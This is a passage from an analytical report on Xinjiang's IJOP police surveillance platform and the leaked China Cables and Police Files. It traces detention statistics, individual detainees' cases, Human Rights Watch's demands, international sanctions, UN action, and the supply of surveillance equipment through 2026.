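The IJOP had "recommended" just over 10,000 of the 23,447 people, or about 43%, for detention or closer examination. The bulletins had shown how many flagged people the authorities detained in one week, but not how many detainees the IJOP had flagged. In Konasheher, IJOP recommendations were evidently a major route into internment, though probably not the only one. Ordinary police investigations or arrest quotas could account for many of the other detentions, but some IJOP recommendations may be missing from the spreadsheets. The 43% does not measure the system's accuracy, because it excludes people whom the IJOP flagged but officials did not detain.

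The youngest person whose case Zenz describes in detail is Rahile Omer, whom police detained in September 2017, when she was 14. The IJOP had flagged her as a "Type 12 person", meaning someone connected to an existing police case. Police had detained both her parents in July but at first left her alone because she was a child and still at school.

Tunsagul Nurmemet was a 21-year-old nursing mother when the IJOP flagged her on 25 June 2017. That was the last day of the week covered by Bulletin No. 14, so she may well be one of the 16,354 people it counts in Kashgar prefecture. In December she received a 16-year sentence for "picking quarrels and provoking trouble" and gathering a crowd to disrupt social order. A public database of detainees already had an entry that appears to be hers. The month of detention and house number match, but the entry gives a different village and lists her as being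 in a camp.

Several recorded reasons for detention bear directly on Human Rights Watch's 2019 findings:

| In the IJOP app or the 2019 report | In the Police Files |
|---|---|
| People who give up smartphones are a "person type" | Officials detained people for using their phones too little |
| Officials look for suspicious phone software | Zapya users went to camps or prison, or under review |
| Having too many children is grounds for attention | Husbands of women with unauthorised pregnancies are a category of detainee |
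| A relative's behaviour can make someone "problematic" | The IJOP flagged Rahile Omer over a connected case |

The detail about phones comes from Axios' *New trove of Xinjiang data includes rare images from inside camps* (2022), which reported that the authorities saw low phone use as an attempt to avoid surveillance. ICIJ found the entries on Zapya and pregnancy. The pregnancy entry belongs to a list of 21 categories of detainee, which is separate from the app's list of 36 person types. The agreement is therefore about the kinds of behaviour that were punished, and does not prove that officials chose these people from the app's menu.

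The files also contain evidence of pressure on officials, who had to complete scored tasks in the app. In 2018 an outside work team criticised Konasheher because a township there took eight days to begin investigating a mother after her one-year breastfeeding exemption ran out. In a speech that June, Chen Quanguo said Beijing was still helping Xinjiang upgrade its "integrated platform" to "a world-class level". ICIJ took this platform to be the IJOP.

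Much of the most shocking material has little to do with the IJOP. Chen told police in May 2017 to shoot detainees who tried to escape, and local instructions for camp guards repeated the order. Photographs from Tekes show guards with clubs and a shackled man in an interrogation chair. This material is important evidence of how the authorities ran the camps, but it cannot confirm how the IJOP chose people for detention.

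### Replies from Beijing and Human Rights Watch

China's foreign ministry called the files "cobbled-together material" by "anti-China forces smearing Xinjiang" (The Journal, 2022). Its spokesman, Wang Wenbin, accused the media of spreading lies and rumours. Liu Pengyu, a spokesman for China's embassy in Washington, told ICIJ that people in Xinjiang were living a "safe, happy and fulfilling life", but did not answer its specific questions about the files. As with the China Cables, the government rejected the whole leak without showing that any document in it was false.

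Human Rights Watch first responded with an unsigned item in its Daily Brief on the day of publication. Human Rights Watch's *China's Secretive System of Mass Incarceration* (2022) summarised the BBC's reporting and noted that the files "echo" the organisation's 2021 finding of crimes against humanity. Kenneth Roth, then its executive director, told the German broadcaster DW that "we have every reason" to believe the files were accurate, and that they matched the many testimonies the organisation had received.

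Wang's comments that week were about the detainees. The Taipei Times article *Xi speaks with Bachelet as files from Xinjiang emerge* (2022) quotes her as saying that the UN human rights chief, then visiting China, "should not look away". She wanted the UN to demand information about the detainees, build a database of them and work for their release. She did not assess the files in these remarks or connect them with the IJOP, so the comparison with her 2019 report relies on the documents and other people's analysis.

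### The prosecution figures of September 2022

In September 2022 Wang commented on the Chinese government's own statistics. Human Rights Watch reported that Xinjiang had prosecuted 540,826 people since 2017, with the annual number falling from 215,823 in 2017 to 44,603 in 2021. Since Chinese courts convict over 99.9% of defendants, almost all of these people would have been found guilty. Wang suggested that the government may have hoped formal prosecutions would attract less attention than the camps, and said that many of the convictions "just add to the crimes against humanity".

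The total comes from figures the regional prosecution office had published that February, not from the Police Files or any other leak. But a leaked list supports Human Rights Watch's further estimate that about half a million people were still in prison. The organisation cited an analysis of prisoners in Konasheher, 99% of whom had received terms of at least five years in 2017, with an average of 9.24 years.

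This list reached outsiders separately from the Police Files. The Xinjiang Victims Database (2024) dates its leak to the end of 2021, and the AFP report *China database reveals the thousands detained in Xinjiang* (2022) described it eleven days before the Police Files came out. But the two leaks may overlap, since the list has over 10,000 names and Zenz cites a spreadsheet in the Police Files whose title refers to 10,407 people in security cases from 2017.

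The estimate of half a million is less certain than the total. Human Rights Watch acknowledged that not everyone convicted had faced political charges. Official figures show that 87% of the sentences in 2017 were for more than five years. Xinjiang's high court had published no such breakdown for later years, when prosecutors brought 60% of the cases. If sentences became shorter after 2017, many of the people prosecuted in those years could already have been free.

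## Calls for accountability and what followed, 2019 to 2026

### What Human Rights Watch asked for in 2019

Human Rights Watch ended its 2019 report on the IJOP app with recommendations to the Chinese government, other governments, the UN and companies. Although Wang researched and wrote the report, the recommendations are the organisation's. Its China director, Sophie Richardson, edited the report, and its lawyers reviewed it.

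Human Rights Watch called on China to shut down the IJOP, delete its data, release everyone in the camps and investigate Chen Quanguo. It also asked China to let UN human rights experts into Xinjiang, and to stop collecting biometric data there until a national law protected people's privacy. China passed a general Personal Information Protection Law in August 2021, but the law allows state bodies to use personal data for their official duties and did not create the independent oversight that Human Rights Watch had asked for.

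Human Rights Watch mainly asked other governments to sanction Chen and other senior officials under laws such as the US Global Magnitsky Act, which allows the US to freeze the assets of foreign human rights abusers and refuse them visas. It also wanted governments to keep surveillance technology from the Chinese authorities, stop public universities from working with the Xinjiang police, and press for an international fact-finding mission. It said CETC belonged on export control lists. The US had already restricted exports to CETC and HBFEC in August 2018, as Human Rights Watch acknowledged in a footnote, but for national security reasons.

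Human Rights Watch asked companies, including CETC, HBFEC, Baidu, Hikvision and the maker of Face++, to end any dealings with the Xinjiang police that contributed to abuses. It made two modest requests of senior UN officials, that they raise the abuses with China in public as well as in private and that they make sure activists could report them safely.

### The finding of crimes against humanity

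The demands became much stronger in April 2021, when Human Rights Watch concluded in *"Break Their Lineage, Break Their Roots"*, a report prepared with a Stanford Law School clinic, that China was committing crimes against humanity. Under international law, these are grave acts, such as unlawful imprisonment or torture, that form part of a widespread or systematic attack on civilians. The US government had accused China of genocide that January, but Human Rights Watch did not, because it had not documented the intent that genocide requires.

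Human Rights Watch now wanted a UN commission of inquiry to identify the people responsible, and prosecutions in other countries' courts. National courts are one of the few routes open to prosecutors, since China does not belong to the International Criminal Court and can veto any UN Security Council referral to it. Richardson, not Wang, spoke for the organisation when it released the report.

The 2021 report drew heavily on research that Human Rights Watch and others had already published, so no single leak explains the new finding. But the China Cables are better evidence for this charge than the app is. A prosecutor would have to show that mass detention was official policy rather than the work of overzealous local police, and the bulletins contain orders from the region's Party command.

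Wang's demands in the years after the leaks were mostly about the detainees and the UN, like her appeal in the week the Police Files came out. When Human Rights Watch (2024) marked two years since a critical UN report on Xinjiang, she said Beijing's refusal to address the crimes showed "the need for a robust follow-up by the UN human rights chief" and member states. JURIST's *HRW* (2024) reports that she repeated the appeal on X.

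### American measures before and after the China Cables

On 7 October 2019 the US Commerce Department put 28 Chinese organisations on its Entity List, which bars American firms from exporting to them without a licence. Twenty were police organisations in Xinjiang, including the regional headquarters. The other eight were technology companies, including Hikvision and Megvii, the maker of Face++. The next day the State Department announced visa restrictions on officials it did not name.

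The China Cables came out almost seven weeks later, so they cannot have caused these measures. Human Rights Watch's report may have contributed, since two of the companies it had addressed in May were now on the list. But witnesses and journalists had also been describing the camps for well over a year.

Congress, too, had begun to act before the leak. The Senate passed a bill on Uyghur human rights in September 2019. The House of Representatives passed a tougher version by 407 votes to 1 on 3 December, nine days after the China Cables appeared. The leak may well have hardened the House's position. President Trump signed a later version into law in June 2020.

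On 9 July 2020 the US Treasury sanctioned Chen, Zhu Hailun, two other officials and the Xinjiang police headquarters under its Global Magnitsky powers. This was the measure closest to what Human Rights Watch had asked for. In its announcement, the Treasury also described the IJOP and, citing unnamed reports, linked it to detention in the camps. Human Rights Watch had made that link in 2018 and the bulletins had confirmed it, so the wording does not show which source persuaded the Treasury.

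The case that the China Cables affected Zhu is stronger. Human Rights Watch's 2019 recommendations name Chen but not Zhu, whereas Zhu's signature is on five of the six leaked documents. But he had been Xinjiang's top security official during the worst of the detentions, so American officials would have had reason to sanction him without the leak.

### Europe, Britain and Canada

On 22 March 2021, the EU, Britain and Canada each sanctioned Zhu, three other officials and the police bureau of the Xinjiang Production and Construction Corps (XPCC), a state paramilitary organisation that runs farms, companies and cities in the region. In coordination with them, the US sanctioned the two officials it had not already listed.

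These governments relied on the leaks more openly. In a joint statement, the American, British and Canadian foreign ministers cited "the Chinese Government's own documents" along with satellite images and testimony. That phrase could also cover published documents such as procurement notices, but Dominic Raab, then Britain's foreign secretary, told Parliament in early 2021 that the evidence included leaked documents. In its reasons for sanctioning Zhu, the EU noted his reputation as the "architect" of the detention programme, the word ICIJ had used in the headline of its profile of him.

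Still, the China Cables had been public for 16 months by then. The leak gave governments evidence they could quote, but the timing probably had more to do with a new American administration that wanted to act with allies.

None of the three sanctioned Chen in March 2021, although he was Zhu's superior and still in office. Canada sanctioned him in December 2024, three years after he left Xinjiang.

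Germany responded faster to the Police Files. On the day of publication, foreign minister Annalena Baerbock raised them with her Chinese counterpart, Wang Yi, and asked for a transparent investigation. That same week the German economy ministry refused to guarantee new Volkswagen investments in China because of the abuses in Xinjiang. Given the timing, the files probably had some influence on the refusal, though the ministry had already been reviewing its guarantees.

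### China's position and its counter-sanctions

China describes its policies in Xinjiang as lawful counter-terrorism and foreign sanctions as interference in its internal affairs. On 9 December 2019, two weeks after the China Cables appeared, the region's governor, Shohrat Zakir, announced that everyone in the training centres had "graduated". The announcement may have been a reply to the leak, but it is not evidence that the leak closed the camps. In *Hardwired Repression*, a study for the Washington research group C4ADS, Kondi (2026) writes that the most visible camps were wound down around 2019 and 2020, and describes this as a tactical shift towards forced labour and less conspicuous control.

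China answered the sanctions with its own. In July 2020 it sanctioned three members of Congress, a US ambassador and a congressional commission. Within hours of the European measures in March 2021, it sanctioned ten people and four organisations, including members of the European Parliament and Adrian Zenz, who would later publish the Police Files. It sanctioned British and Canadian politicians within days. The European Parliament responded to the retaliation by freezing its approval of an investment agreement with China. China had already sanctioned Human Rights Watch in December 2019, but over Hong Kong.

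### Bans on goods made with forced labour

The Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act, which the US enacted in December 2021, has the widest economic reach of the measures. Since June 2022, customs officers have presumed that anything made wholly or partly in Xinjiang involves forced labour, and importers have to prove otherwise to bring the goods in. The law has little to do with the IJOP. Congress acted mainly on research into factories, cotton and the transfer of workers. The police leaks described the coercion behind those transfers but were not needed to show which products came from the region.

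The EU adopted its own ban on goods made with forced labour in 2024, to apply from December 2027. It covers goods wherever they are made and contains no presumption that those from Xinjiang involve forced labour, so European authorities will have to prove each case.

### The UN: a visit, an assessment and a lost vote

Michelle Bachelet, then the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, visited China from 23 to 28 May 2022. The visit nominally met the 2019 demand for access, but Chinese officials controlled the conditions, and Bachelet said at the end that it had not been an investigation. The Police Files came out on the second day, which made it much harder for her to treat the trip as routine diplomacy but did not give her any more access.

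Her office published its assessment on 31 August 2022, minutes before her term ended. It concluded that the detentions in Xinjiang "may constitute" crimes against humanity. This is more cautious than Human Rights Watch's finding but carries more weight with governments because it comes from the UN. The office had interviewed 40 former residents of Xinjiang, 26 of whom had been detained or had worked in facilities there, and compared their accounts with Chinese laws, official statistics, satellite images and leaked documents.

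Bachelet had announced in September 2021 that her office was finishing the assessment, so the Police Files cannot have prompted it, though they may have made it harder to shelve. China rejected the findings in a long reply that the UN published with the assessment.

The US, Britain and several other countries then asked the UN Human Rights Council to debate the assessment. On 6 October 2022 the council refused by 19 votes to 17, with 11 abstentions. Indonesia, Pakistan and the United Arab Emirates were among the Muslim-majority countries that voted with China. The motion asked for far less than the commission of inquiry that Human Rights Watch wanted. The leaks were already public and the UN's own office had judged the abuses grave, so a lack of evidence does not explain the result.

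### The position in 2026

Human Rights Watch's *China: Decade of Impunity for Crimes Against Uyghurs*, published on 27 August 2026, quotes only one member of the organisation's staff, the China researcher Yalkun Uluyol. He said the international community's earlier strong response had "fizzled". The demands in the statement are therefore his and the organisation's, not Wang's.

Human Rights Watch reported that some camps appeared to have closed but that hundreds of thousands of Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims were still in prison, an estimate it again based on official figures. It asked more governments to sanction officials and ban goods made with forced labour, and asked the EU to list Xinjiang as a high-risk area in its forced labour database. At the UN, it called for a joint statement and a dedicated discussion of Xinjiang, four years after the Human Rights Council voted down a debate.

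The organisation did not repeat its 2019 demand that China shut down the IJOP. It mentioned mass surveillance only in a list of continuing abuses, and gave much more space to forced labour, family separation and pressure on Uyghurs abroad.

Volker Türk, Bachelet's successor, said in February 2026 he regretted China's lack of follow-up on his office's recommendations. Human Rights Watch pointed out that the office itself had published no substantive update on Xinjiang since 2022. The Network of Chinese Human Rights Defenders concluded in *China: Repression Deepens as Abuses Go Unaddressed at UN* (2026) that Chinese officials had faced no serious scrutiny at the UN.

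There was also little sign of pressure from Washington. Human Rights Watch's *Responding to Xi and Trump's Illiberal World Order* (2026) predicted that human rights would almost certainly be off the agenda when Xi Jinping visited President Trump that September. The energy of the earlier response had "largely dissipated", according to ChinaFile's *The Global Cost of Ignoring Xinjiang* (2026).

In November, Radio Free Asia reported that Rahile Omer had died at 23 in a women's prison while serving a 12-year sentence, according to Human Rights Watch's *Reported Death of Uyghur Woman Detained Since Age 14* (2026). The IJOP had flagged her when she was 14, and her photograph was in the Police Files. Publicity had made her one of the best-known detainees in Xinjiang, but it did not lead to her release. A Taiwanese report, 轉角國際 udn Global's *維吾爾少女奧馬爾之死* (2026), links her sentence to a judgement that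 she had not "transformed" well. The leaked camp manual also made transformation a condition of release.

### Who still supplies the police

Procurement records are a source on surveillance in Xinjiang that does not depend on leaks, and Human Rights Watch had used them in 2018 to describe the IJOP. Kondi (2026), in *Monitoring the Frontier*, examined them on a much larger scale for C4ADS, covering Xinjiang, Tibet, Inner Mongolia and Hong Kong. Tatlow and Feng (2026), in *How China surveils the "Five Poisons"*, put the total at 346,298 records, of which 112,077 came from Xinjiang's government and date from September 2020 to April 2025.

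The team searched for 165 Chinese terms, such as "facial recognition" and "big data", and flagged any record that contained at least two. According to Introvigne's *The Paper Trail of Repression* (2026), this produced 368 contracts in Xinjiang, about one in every 300 records. Of these, 55 (15%) listed a police bureau as the buyer. Kondi calls such bureaus the primary buyers of surveillance equipment across the four regions, but most of the flagged contracts in Xinjiang list other buyers. Some may be for schools or hospitals, and the most sensitive police contracts may never appear on public websites. A contract for cameras does not show whether their images go to the IJOP.

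Kondi found that Hikvision, on the Entity List since October 2019, was still a major manufacturer of the equipment. This does not mean anyone broke the rules, because the list restricts what American firms can sell to Hikvision, not what Hikvision can sell to Chinese police, and China's own industry can now make most of what they need.

American parts still reach the region. In October 2024 a vocational school run by the XPCC, which the US had sanctioned in July 2020, ordered a system with 15 Hikvision face scanners. The scanners alert staff with a photograph when a student breaks curfew. Kondi found that the order specified Intel processors and Nvidia or AMD graphics cards, all too weak to fall under US controls on advanced chips. Kondi recommends that exporters of such hardware check where it ends up after shipment, and that the US make them more clearly liable when it reaches military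 or intelligence users.
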